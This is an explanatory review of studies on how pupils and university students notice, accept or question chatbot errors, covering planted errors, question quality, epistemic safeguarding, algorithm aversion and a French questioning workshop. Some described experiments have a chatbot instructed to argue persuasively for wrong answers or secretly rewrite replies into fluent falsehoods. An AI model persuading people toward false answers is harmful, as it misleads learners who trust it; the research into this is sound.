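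### Errors hidden in a working chatbot

Some researchers have put errors into working chatbots so that participants can ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a screenshot. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make some factual mistakes. The learners, who were not school pupils, worked in an online environment that Stevens News compares to the course platform Coursera. They had reading materials and could use the internet, but most struggled to detect the errors. Those who missed them learned less and became less confident in their own ability.

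This suggests that the lack of outside sources was not the main reason the Estonian pupils accepted so many wrong answers. Learners might be more likely to check a chatbot's answers if it indicated which ones were uncertain. Ozturk and colleagues cite a finding by Li's team that learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. As with the Estonian text, this would show better judgement only if the learners still accepted the right answers.

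Few experiments have shown pupils wrong answers. Helal, Holthaus and colleagues studied how primary-school children respond to mistakes by a robot that teaches maths using ChatGPT (*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*). Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops in which 115 children aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots, and secretly planted errors in the chatbots' replies. Another AI model graded each child's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, detail and coherence. If any of the three was poor, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be false but still fluent. The children could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was happening.

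The errors stopped once a child's instructions were good enough. This rewards children for writing clearer instructions, but they might wrongly conclude that a chatbot with clear instructions doesn't make things up. Some children also saw many more errors than others as a result, so researchers would need to know how many each child had seen to compare how well they notice errors.

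## What pupils did when working with a chatbot on school tasks

In one worksheet task, Emma wants to buy whichever of three plastic toys is easiest to recycle, and a picture shows the different recycling code stamped on each toy. A chatbot that can't see the picture can give only general recycling advice if a pupil asks which toy Emma should buy. If the pupil instead asks which code marks the plastic that is easiest to recycle, the chatbot will give an answer the pupil can match to the picture.

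In *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT* (2025), Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues gave problems like this to 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 at four schools in south-west France. Each pupil had an hour to solve six problems with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and could ask it any number of questions. Every problem came with a suggested question. Half were good, and half left out information ChatGPT needed. Pupils judged each suggestion, then used it or wrote their own question. They rated every answer from 1 to 3 and finally explained the solution in their own words.

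These pupils could respond to a bad answer by asking again, unlike the Estonian pupils in Puppart and Aru's experiment, who saw screenshots. The bad answers were ones ChatGPT produced during the lesson, often because the question was poor, not ones the researchers had chosen.

### Weak questions and incomplete answers

The pupils could barely tell good suggestions from weak ones. Their average d′ was 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Pupils would get that score by approving 58% of the good suggestions and 50% of the weak ones. When pupils wrote their own questions, they got satisfactory answers more often than with the weak suggestions but less often than with the good ones.

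However, some of the good and weak suggestions were hard to tell apart. For example, approving the weak suggestion "What makes us unable to see the whole spectrum?" was not much of a mistake, since the good version was a similar question about which physical property makes certain waves invisible to the human eye.

Pupils did no better at judging the answers. Abdelghani and colleagues counted an answer as satisfactory only if it explicitly contained the information needed to solve the problem. By this standard, the pupils' average d′ was 0.07, so their ratings hardly distinguished satisfactory answers from the rest.

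Some of the unsatisfactory answers were vague rather than false. In one problem, pupils had to work out which fossils in a picture of rock layers were the oldest. One unsatisfactory answer absurdly put the oldest fossils 50 km down, about four times as deep as anyone has ever drilled. Another said they were several metres or tens of metres down, depending on their age and the geology of the region, which is vague and doesn't solve the problem.

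Abdelghani and colleagues report that pupils often gave unsatisfactory answers the top rating of 3, which meant that the answer provided exactly what the exercise required. A 2, which meant that the information was general or incomplete, would often have been fairer.

After an unsatisfactory answer, pupils reworded their question or asked a follow-up only 8% of the time on average. They had about ten minutes for each problem, including the ratings, so some may have noticed that an answer was incomplete and filled the gap themselves. But they explained only 51% of the problems correctly, although a good question would have got them the solution to any of the six. Pupils who asked more follow-ups after weak answers solved more problems, even allowing for how many satisfactory answers they had received. Asking again may have helped, or the pupils who did it may have been more diligent.

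Pupils often accepted weak answers even on problems where they had said beforehand that they were very confident of knowing the solution, so confidence made little difference. This may not contradict the evidence that knowledge helps pupils find errors, because the pupils were rating their own confidence, which may have been misplaced. Pupils could also have caught many of the weak answers by rereading the exercise. For example, a pupil doesn't need to know any geology to see that "several metres" fails to name a fossil in the picture.

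Pupils using current chatbots can often photograph the whole worksheet, so the chatbot is less likely to miss what is in the picture. They can still leave out other information it needs, such as the method their teacher wants them to use.

### Pupils who said they knew ChatGPT well

Before starting, the pupils filled in a questionnaire about AI. Those who reported more knowledge and use of ChatGPT were slightly worse at judging both the suggested questions and the answers. Both correlations were −0.30, so this part of the questionnaire accounts for about 9% of the variation between pupils in each. Abdelghani and colleagues suspect that pupils who use ChatGPT without training pick up misconceptions about it.

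Overconfidence is another possible explanation. The six statements on knowledge and use included "I know ChatGPT's limitations", which a pupil could easily believe mistakenly, and one about ChatGPT making the pupil more confident about schoolwork. The total therefore combines experience with self-assurance, and either could explain the result. Each pupil's d′ is also a rough measure because it is based on only six problems.

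A separate part of the questionnaire measured pupils' belief that ChatGPT is reliable. This belief had no reported link with how well they judged its answers. That fits the distinction between readiness to accept answers and the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since a pupil can trust ChatGPT and still judge its answers well.

Pupils who reported more concern about fairness and ethics in AI asked slightly more follow-up questions (the correlation with scores on the concern scale was −0.26; according to the researchers, a lower score meant more concern). The scale is hard to interpret because it includes worries about false information and privacy, but also a statement that ChatGPT can reduce learning time and so improve exam results.

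A French workshop on questioning a chatbot's answers later used the same problems as its exercises (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026).

### Researching a topic

Few German pupils asked follow-up questions either. *How should we teach chatbot interaction to students?* (Klar, 2024) recorded the screens of eight pupils aged 15 to 18 during a lesson of about 50 minutes in July 2023. The pupils looked for a research question on a topic of their choice, such as Martin Luther King or modern colonialism in Africa, and could use ChatGPT-3.5, the web and anything else they liked.

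Six of the pupils asked ChatGPT a total of 44 ordinary questions, for example about the battle of the Teutoburg Forest. Four asked it once each to clarify a concept, and only one pupil asked a follow-up question. Five pupils searched the web a total of 12 times, but only one went back and forth between web searches and the chatbot. The published counts do not separate searches to check an answer from searches for something new.

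In interviews after the lesson, several pupils said that chatbots have limits, and one said that they cannot give "hard facts". But the group had mostly asked ChatGPT for facts. One pupil had asked where the Nazi gold is, and a chatbot in 2023 could easily have made up an answer. Only three of the eight pupils said they had used a chatbot for school before, so pupils with more practice may behave differently.

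Klar followed this pilot with *Using ChatGPT is easy, using it effectively is tough?* (2025), an experiment with 106 secondary-school pupils. According to Sivenas, the pupils had 20 minutes to research cognitive biases (systematic errors in thinking), and Klar analysed their chat logs, tests and questionnaires. One group received a short introduction to adapting a chatbot's answers, some suggested prompts, and settings for answer length and difficulty. These pupils asked the chatbot to adapt its answers an average of 6.0 times, compared with 2.5 in the other group.

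The guidance changed what pupils typed, but both groups learned about the same amount and were highly satisfied. Asking for a shorter or simpler answer doesn't check whether it is correct, because a chatbot can simplify a false statement as easily as a true one. A simpler answer may still help a pupil who didn't understand the original well enough to compare it with her textbook.

Pupils sometimes notice errors without being prompted. In the computer science lessons described in *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP*, one pupil wrote that ChatGPT had hallucinated, but no other pupil's comments questioned its credibility. The others may have received accurate answers or missed the errors.

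### Practising maths with GPT-4

Relying on a chatbot can also harm a pupil's learning when its answers are right. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in three grades of a Turkish high school. One group practised maths with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had safeguards meant to protect learning. A third group practised without either.

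The first version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that when pupils later had to work without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice, and that when they succeeded in using it this way, they did worse on their own.

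The lower scores don't show that pupils believed wrong answers. A pupil who copied 20 correct solutions would also have had little practice, and checking them against a textbook would not have taught her to solve the next problem. On this account, she would have needed to attempt each problem before looking at the chatbot's answer, which would also have given her an answer of her own to compare with it.

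### University students who saw wrong answers

Two studies of university students show in more detail what people do when a chatbot makes mistakes while they are using it. The first is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5 in 2023. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), 39 students, most of them studying physics or another technical subject, had 30 minutes to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Twenty-seven of the students could use ChatGPT, and the other 12 could use a search engine.

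Both groups did badly, averaging 1.04 out of 12 points with ChatGPT and 1.83 with the search engine. Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero. The ChatGPT group pasted in the question unchanged in 42% of their queries, compared with 4% in the search group, and took 62% of their final answers from ChatGPT. One of them said, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it."

Physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers to be correct, so even a student who could spot every error would usually have had no correct answer to copy. The search group had only 12 students, nine of whom took part online, while all the ChatGPT users took part in person. The difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT made students less careful.

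Students could also rate ChatGPT's answers as good, neutral or bad. They rated 91% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones as good. These percentages match the others in the paper only if one leaves out the neutral ratings. The percentages give a d′ of about 1.16, well above the 0.37 and 0.73 of the two groups of Estonian pupils, so the physics students were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they accepted slightly more of the wrong ones. Krupp and colleagues stress the 57%, which on its own makes the physics students look like worse judges than the Estonians.

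Copying may depend heavily on the task. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) found input that looked copied and pasted in only 6.9% of conversations from school lessons where the teacher had written the chatbot's instructions.

Over-reliance seems to have been rare in the second study, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2023, 182 students at an American university used ChatGPT-4 during short quizzes in maths, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The researchers analysed 315 conversations, each about one quiz question. They used another model, GPT-4o, to label whether ChatGPT was right, whether its answer was relevant to the student's question, and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants marked the final answers.

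| ChatGPT's answer | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant (212) | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Right but not relevant (47) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong (56) | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. They count a case as "inappropriate reliance" only if a student followed a wrong or irrelevant answer and then got the question wrong, which happened in 14 of the 315 conversations. More often, in 46 cases, students ignored a good answer and got the question wrong.

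But ChatGPT was wrong in only 56 conversations, and students followed it in 30 of them, or 54%. They followed 62% of the right and relevant answers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and d′ is only about 0.21. Over-reliance was rare mainly because ChatGPT was rarely wrong, and there is little sign that students could tell when it was.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's labels, which agreed with human experts in somewhat more than 85% of the cases checked. A few mislabelled conversations could change the 54% considerably. The labels are also crude. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave two results for the same calculation, −617.00 and then −618.67, and GPT-4o labelled the answer wrong because the results were inconsistent. A student who used the second figure, which is correct, would still count as having followed a wrong answer. Such cases may help explain why 17 of the 30 students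 who followed a "wrong" answer got the question right.

Half of the students who followed a correct and relevant answer still got the question wrong. One asked how heat is related to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. The student then divided by 20, apparently the temperature in degrees Celsius, instead of 293, the temperature in kelvins, which the formula requires. Checking the formula would not have caught this mistake, because the formula was right.

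Other students, like the French pupils, left out what ChatGPT needed to know. One asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding limits in calculus, but did not include the problem. ChatGPT replied that it could not answer without the question. This failure is easy to notice, unlike the vague answers about fossils. Students almost never followed such answers, but most of them still got the quiz question wrong.

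### Checks that leave no record

Researchers observing live use can see how often a chatbot makes mistakes, what pupils typed beforehand and whether they asked again, which they cannot learn by planting errors. But pupils in live use do not all see the same errors. In the French study, pupils who were better at judging suggested questions also tended to receive more satisfactory answers (a correlation of 0.86), so they had fewer chances to accept a bad one. In the Estonian study, every pupil saw the same four wrong answers, which makes their judgement easier to compare.

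Chat logs also don't record most of the ways pupils check answers. A pupil can compare an answer with her textbook, ask her sister or leave out a sentence she doubts, and the log will look the same as if she had believed the answer. The 8% figure from France shows how rarely pupils went back to ChatGPT after a weak answer, but some of those who didn't go back may have doubted the answer and turned to what they already knew. The researchers had also given pupils different sets of problems in different orders to stop them working together, which made it harder to check with a classmate.

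Screen recordings capture more than logs of ChatGPT conversations, which would have missed the 12 web searches in Klar's pilot. But recordings don't capture work on paper, and Krupp and colleagues let their students use pen, paper and a calculator.

The French pupils were probably more attentive than usual because they had to rate every answer and knew that the researchers could read their questions. But the work didn't count towards a grade, so they had less reason to check that it was right.

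Interviews can reveal some checks that leave no record. Krupp and colleagues spoke to 20 of the ChatGPT users for a few minutes after the test. One had noticed that ChatGPT "contradicted itself a bit" but could still see the idea behind the answer and judge whether it made sense. If a student did this and then used the answer, the chat log would look the same as if they had copied it without reading.

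## What pupils do after they learn that a chatbot makes mistakes

In autumn 2025, pupils at three high schools on the rural edge of Athens asked ChatGPT-5 questions that Sivenas had chosen because they produced false answers in earlier tests. After looking up the right answers, some pupils described how they planned to use chatbots in future. Few other studies have examined so directly whether knowing about errors stops pupils from using a chatbot to learn new things.

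### A Greek lesson with real errors

All 109 pupils were 16, and only 34 had used generative AI before. The teaching took about eight hours over three days, as part of a school course called Technology. After an hour's introduction to generative AI, pupils spent three hours exploring ChatGPT and three on set tasks. They looked up a topic that interested them, wrote a CV for an imaginary summer job, summarised a document and a video, made an image, and generated a quiz on a subject they found hard. They also asked ChatGPT to explain a difficult idea as if to a child of 7, then 10, then 14.

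Sivenas showed the class examples of ChatGPT-5 inventing scientific facts and getting historical and geographical details wrong. The pupils asked it the same questions, looked up the correct answers, and then tried to catch it making something up on a topic they chose. The paper does not report how many succeeded.

On the last day, 36 pupil volunteers gave interviews of eight to ten minutes. Twenty-nine saw ChatGPT as a way to expand their knowledge of a topic. Having seen it make mistakes, they preferred to ask about topics they already knew something about, so that they would stay in control if it hallucinated. The other seven still expected it to give them new knowledge and did not question what it wrote.

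Twenty-one of the 36 pupils doubted the accuracy or quality of ChatGPT's answers. Nine pupils said that answers need checking, which could take a lot of time.

All 21 doubters had read the warning below ChatGPT's text box, which Sivenas gives as "ChatGPT may reply wrongfully". But 20 of them thought it might refer to mathematical calculations and did not connect it with invented facts. A pupil who reads the warning this way might redo a sum but not check a date. The American girls in Solyst and colleagues' study assumed the opposite, that a computer could not get a maths question wrong. It is unclear whether the Greek pupils still thought the warning might be about calculations after the lesson or were recalling what they had thought before it.

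### Epistemic safeguarding and calibrated trust

The pupils plan to use the chatbot only for subjects they already know something about, where they can notice and ignore its errors. Sivenas calls this plan epistemic safeguarding ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge).

Sivenas distinguishes this from calibrated trust, in which people adjust their trust to how reliable they find the machine. The Greek pupils instead relied on their own knowledge to decide where to use the chatbot at all.

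Calibrated trust and epistemic safeguarding can lead pupils to opposite decisions. A chatbot is probably reliable on the photoelectric effect because many textbooks cover it, so a pupil with calibrated trust would mostly believe its explanation even if she had forgotten the lesson. A pupil who practised epistemic safeguarding would not ask about a lesson she had forgotten, because she could not easily spot errors in the answer. On the history of the small village where they both grew up, the first pupil should expect errors and trust the chatbot little, but the second could ask freely because she would recognise many of the errors.

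The Swedish pupils who avoided asking ChatGPT purely factual questions were closer to calibrated trust, because they based their rule on the weaknesses they believed it had. To use such a rule, pupils need a fairly accurate idea of where chatbots fail. Epistemic safeguarding is attractive to beginners because they only have to judge what they themselves know, although people also misjudge their own knowledge.

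### Plans made straight after a lesson

It is unclear how many pupils planned to keep to familiar subjects. Sivenas gives no separate count for this plan, but lists 29 pupils under the heading "generating new knowledge", which sounds like the opposite. The 29 and the seven who did not question ChatGPT add up to 36, the total number of interviewees, so they may be separate groups. If so, up to 81% of the interviewees planned to restrict their use. If the seven were among the 29, at most 61% did.

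The heading makes more sense if pupils can know a topic without knowing a particular fact about it. A pupil who has studied the First World War might ask about a battle she has never heard of. The answer would add to what she already knew, and she could perhaps tell whether it fitted the rest of the war, but she could not check the number of casualties from memory.

The interviewees were volunteers who had just taken part in lessons that drew attention to ChatGPT's errors, so a cautious plan was the obvious answer to a question about future use. The timetable allowed ten minutes for the interviews, but 36 separate conversations of at least eight minutes would take nearly five hours. There may have been several interviewers, or pupils may have answered in groups, where they could copy one another's plans.

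Sivenas also observes that pupils often asked ChatGPT to explain things they partly understood, for example "like I'm seven years old". This is weak evidence for epistemic safeguarding, because one of the set tasks was to ask for exactly that.

About two thirds of the 109 pupils had not used generative AI before, so their plan did not mean cutting back on existing use. The errors Sivenas selected also made up a much larger share of their experience with AI than errors would in ordinary use. The lesson does not seem to have put pupils off altogether, since in the questionnaire they rated the statement "I will use AI to solve problems in daily life" 3.4 out of 5 on average. But they answered it only once, after the lesson, and no comparison group had the same lessons without the errors, so the rating cannot show whether the errors changed their minds.

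Attitudes formed in a lesson can also change quickly with use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked university students learning to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code. Just under half trusted it more after a lecture. After those students had used Copilot for a longer project, trust rose further in 49% of them and fell in 40%. Sivenas acknowledges that only a study lasting a term or a year could show whether epistemic safeguarding is a beginner's strategy or a lasting habit.

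People who have had no such lesson seem less inclined to change what they do. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' reactions to different kinds of chatbot error. After a hallucination, about 15% expected to change how they used AI and 18% expressed distrust, while 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes.

### Errors that pupils ran into themselves

Eighteen of the 21 Chinese pupils whom Zhou interviewed knew that a chatbot can be convincing and wrong, usually because they had run into errors when using one for schoolwork. One pupil had thought of it as "a super smart teacher that never made mistakes" until it got a physics problem wrong and the pupil's homework received a bad mark. The pupil now called it a "knowledgeable parrot" that sometimes makes up stories.

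Many of these pupils stopped using the chatbot for a particular task after it made errors (sixteen described doing so), but they seldom gave it up completely. One asked for help with a difficult calculus problem in physics and got two wrong answers with made-up reasoning. The pupil found it quicker to solve the problem alone and have a teacher check the result than to correct the chatbot. Another wanted an experiment for the school laboratory, but the chatbot kept suggesting unrealistic designs, so the pupil planned one with a lab partner, using equipment the school had.

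These pupils were responding to evidence that the chatbot could not do a particular job, which is closer to calibrated trust than to the Greek pupils' plan. They could do this because the failures were easy to see. A pupil doesn't need to know much science to notice that an experiment requires equipment her school doesn't own. She may see no reason to stop using the chatbot, though, if it gives a plausible but wrong explanation of a topic she has never studied.

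Most also changed how they worked with the chatbot. Fifteen learned to ask more precise questions. One had received a shallow answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and now specified the physics to use, the school level and a step-by-step explanation. Nineteen reworked the answers before using them. One compared the chatbot's paragraphs to bricks for a house the pupil would design. Another admitted changing only the wording in simple homework, which does not correct errors.

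Knowing that chatbots make mistakes did not always make pupils careful. The pupil with the bad mark in physics also saved an hour a day by pasting physics problems into DeepSeek. Another, who had seen a chatbot give conflicting answers to the same problem, said, "Now I never trust it to give me a final answer." Yet this pupil and the one who dropped the chatbot for calculus both handed in unchecked answers when a deadline was close.

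The same gap appears with unfamiliar topics. One of the 16 pupils who had grown warier of fluent wording still described accepting fluent explanations of new physics concepts. Some of these habits may date from before the pupils became warier. The interviews were in Mandarin, whose verbs have no tenses, so the present tense in the English quotations does not reliably show when the pupils had these habits.

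In Shanghai, too, most of the pupils interviewed by Qiu and colleagues kept using chatbots after poor replies, and many blamed their own questions. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing education, found that 41% of high-school pupils trusted generative AI's output, compared with 17% of college students and 19% of university students. The pupils' attitudes were also more stable and increasingly positive. Older students may notice more errors because they know more, or because they use AI for harder work, where it makes more mistakes.

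### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have also found that some people give up on a machine too readily after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments in which adults could rely on a statistical model or a person to make forecasts. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the students' real results. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten forecasts would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

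The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's own and would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

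Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a person's. The model did better in 83% of these cases, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this with drivers who forgive themselves for choosing a slow route but lose confidence in a satnav that makes the same mistake.

A chatbot's answers to school questions are usually right, whereas the people in the experiment saw repeated errors, because they watched 15 numerical forecasts and such forecasts are nearly always at least slightly off. They could also fall back on their own forecasts. Pupils have their own answers mainly in subjects they know, so algorithm aversion should make them drop the chatbot in those subjects first. The Greek pupils planned to do the opposite and keep using it for familiar subjects, so their plan looks more like a wish to supervise the chatbot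 than like aversion.

In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This supports the idea that control matters. The Chinese pupils who reworked a chatbot's answers had this kind of control, which may have made them more comfortable using the answers, whether or not they had corrected any errors.

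In more recent work with generative AI, people reacted less strongly to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

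| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance, if the tool keeps the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by the reward. People who saw more failures bid less, as Anthis and colleagues had expected. But their bids were only 6 cents lower, while the difference in success rates would justify 20 cents. Bids were furthest below the tool's value when it was most reliable. People may have bid cautiously because they disliked the risk of losing money, or because they had to write the tool's instructions and doubted that they could.

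Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more than failures on complicated ones, but found no significant difference in the bids. A pupil who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may therefore be no more likely to stop using it than one who sees it fail at a hard problem.

### Errors that nobody points out

In these experiments, as in the Greek lesson, people found out when the machine was wrong, but pupils often do not. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. American undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for.

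In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation was about a question where the student had little confidence, and the chatbot always disagreed with the student's original answer.

| Did students learn the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded in the fifth, after four right answers | Persuaded in the fifth, after four wrong answers |
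|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 61% |
| No | 90% | 89% |

Students who learned the right answers became warier of a chatbot that kept being wrong, although most still went along with its answers. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference. The two rows come from separate experiments, but a third randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and again found that they responded to a chatbot's record only when they got feedback.

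Some of the students without feedback rated the chatbot that was always wrong as incorrect more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were aware of the errors, but not enough to affect what they did.

This may explain why a bad mark made such an impression on the Chinese pupil. A mark comes from someone else and shows that a particular answer was wrong. But one of Zhou's pupils trusted chatbots most for homework that the teacher would not mark carefully, where such feedback is least likely. Pupils who copy chatbot answers only into unmarked work could go months without learning how often those answers are wrong.

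### What a pupil gains and loses by keeping to familiar subjects

Suppose a chatbot gives a pupil 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. She notices 7 of the errors if the subject is familiar and 2 if it is unfamiliar, so she may believe the other 3 or 8, respectively. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a 10% error rate is probably too high for school questions in late 2026.

On these numbers, the pupil avoids five false beliefs by keeping to the familiar subject. To see what she gives up, suppose also that she notices an error only when she already knows the point in question. She must then already know 70 of the 100 points on the familiar subject and 20 on the unfamiliar one. The last column of the table adds an external check that finds and corrects 9 of the 10 errors.

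| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject | Unfamiliar subject, with external check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points she already knew | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| New and true things she learns | 27 | 72 | 79 |
| False things she believes | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| False, as a share of what she newly believes | 10% | 10% | about 1% |

The pupil forms fewer false beliefs about the familiar subject only because she forms fewer new beliefs about it overall. In both subjects, one in ten of her new beliefs is false. Epistemic safeguarding prevents her from forming 5 false beliefs, but also 45 true ones, while the external check removes most of the false beliefs and keeps the true ones.

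Looking up all 80 new points on the unfamiliar subject would take four hours, at three minutes each. The nine Greek pupils who mentioned checking were right that it could be slow, and a pupil who knows she will not check has a better reason to stay with subjects she knows.

As chatbots improve, a pupil who keeps to familiar subjects gives up more right answers for each error she avoids. If only 2 answers in 100 were wrong and she noticed the same proportions of errors, she would avoid about one false belief and give up about 49 true ones. Estonian pupils who read the text about ChatGPT's errors that Puppart and Aru gave them also rejected more right answers.

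One objection to this arithmetic is that the pupil could still learn the 45 true things from a textbook or a teacher. She may even learn them better that way, in which case she loses only some convenience. The loss is greater for a pupil who has nobody to ask and finds the textbook hard to follow.

Second, background knowledge can help a pupil spot errors on points she has never learned. Suppose she knows that light arrives in packets, that each packet's energy depends on its colour, and that each electron absorbs one packet. She can then work out that brighter light of the same colour will not give each electron more energy. With this understanding, fewer than one in ten of her new beliefs about the subject would be false. Background knowledge helps less with names, dates and quotations, which can seldom be worked out from other facts.

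Pupils who ask only about familiar subjects also give up much of what they want a chatbot for. The Greek teenagers whom Ντρενογιάννη and colleagues interviewed used chatbots mostly in subjects where they felt weak or that mattered less to their plans. A pupil who needs help with chemistry gains little from asking only about history. She could still use the chatbot in her strong subjects to test herself, get comments on an essay or hear a familiar idea explained another way, because an error there is less likely to mislead her.

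### When knowing something is not enough

The Greek pupils planned to ask about topics they knew "something about", which could mean anything from a year's study to a half-remembered lesson. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that even confident people can be talked out of a right answer. For each student, the researchers picked the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot then argued for the wrong answer.

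Among students who had received no feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time after four right answers and 48% after four wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It succeeded most often, 67% of the time, with students who had seen it proved right four times in a row. Of these conditions, this is the closest to pupils' experience of a good chatbot, because such a chatbot is usually right and marked homework often confirms its answers. A good record gives pupils reason to trust the next answer, but it can also lead them to give up knowledge that would have exposed an error.

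The 67% figure overstates the danger for pupils. Unlike an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake, this one was instructed to persuade students. The conversations lasted up to five minutes, and students could not look anything up. When students saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The researchers also chose questions that students tended to get wrong, so some of the confident right answers may have been lucky guesses.

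Learners who know little about a subject often miss a chatbot's errors, even when they have time and sources. In the experiment by Li and colleagues with a faulty statistics chatbot, learners had on average about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News, although they had an incentive to report errors and could look things up. This is close to the 2 in 10 assumed above for an unfamiliar subject. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

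The result also suggests that the example is optimistic in assuming that an external check catches 9 errors in 10. To catch an error this way, a pupil has to look up the right point, find a good source and notice that it disagrees with the chatbot.

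## Lessons that teach pupils to question an answer

Teachers can explain how chatbots fail, have pupils practise judging answers, or have them practise looking answers up. Puppart and Aru gave Estonian pupils a text that mostly explained how chatbots fail. Pupils who read it rejected more right answers, with no clear drop in the number of wrong answers they accepted. A workshop in France combined explanation with practice and had more effect on what pupils did.

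### A two-hour workshop

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues report on 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. Seventy-six took a two-hour workshop, and the other 40 had no training. The instructors briefly explained how language models produce text and why they hallucinate, give biased answers or go along with the user. Pupils practised habits that work with any chatbot: giving it the context it needs, asking for a step-by-step explanation, asking about anything missing, and checking that the answer is plausible and consistent.

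Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The untrained group had the same session. The problems and their suggested questions came from the set that other French pupils had worked through with GPT-3.5. Again, half of the suggested questions were well specified, giving the chatbot the context it needed, and half were underspecified, so the chatbot would probably give a general or incomplete answer. The researchers did not tell the pupils about this difference. They gave them the problems on paper so that they could not paste them into the chatbot.

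In an invented example, a problem describes a bean plant whose leaves turned yellow after two weeks in a dark cupboard. The question "Why do a plant's leaves turn yellow?" is underspecified, so a chatbot could reply with common causes, such as too much water or too little iron, without mentioning the dark. A well-specified question would be "Why do a bean plant's leaves turn yellow after two weeks in the dark?", which should lead to the explanation that the plant needs light to make chlorophyll, its green pigment.

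The pupils who had taken the workshop accepted 51.5% of the underspecified suggestions, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Together, these figures suggest that workshop pupils accepted an underspecified suggestion without asking a follow-up question in about 21% of cases, compared with about 48% for untrained pupils.

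The workshop seems to have improved what pupils did about weak questions more than their ability to recognise them. Workshop pupils were only slightly better at telling the two sorts of suggestion apart (a d′ of 0.53, against 0.28), and chance could explain the difference. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of the earlier French study, reports that when untrained pupils had just judged a suggestion to be poor, they still used it 76% of the time.

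Pupils also need to know how to write a better question. When untrained pupils rejected a well-specified suggestion, they scored 4.3 points lower on average than when they accepted one. Pupils who had practised writing their own questions in a workshop scored 1.6 points higher when they rejected one. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the untrained pupils replaced good questions with worse ones because they did not know which information to keep.

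### Ratings and marks

Pupils rated each of the chatbot's answers, and the ratings of those who took the workshop depended more than other pupils' ratings on whether the suggested question was well specified. One version of the paper describes the workshop pupils' judgements as more accurate, while another says only that they were more sensitive to how the question was specified. The second description is safer, because a chatbot can answer a vague question correctly and a precise one incorrectly.

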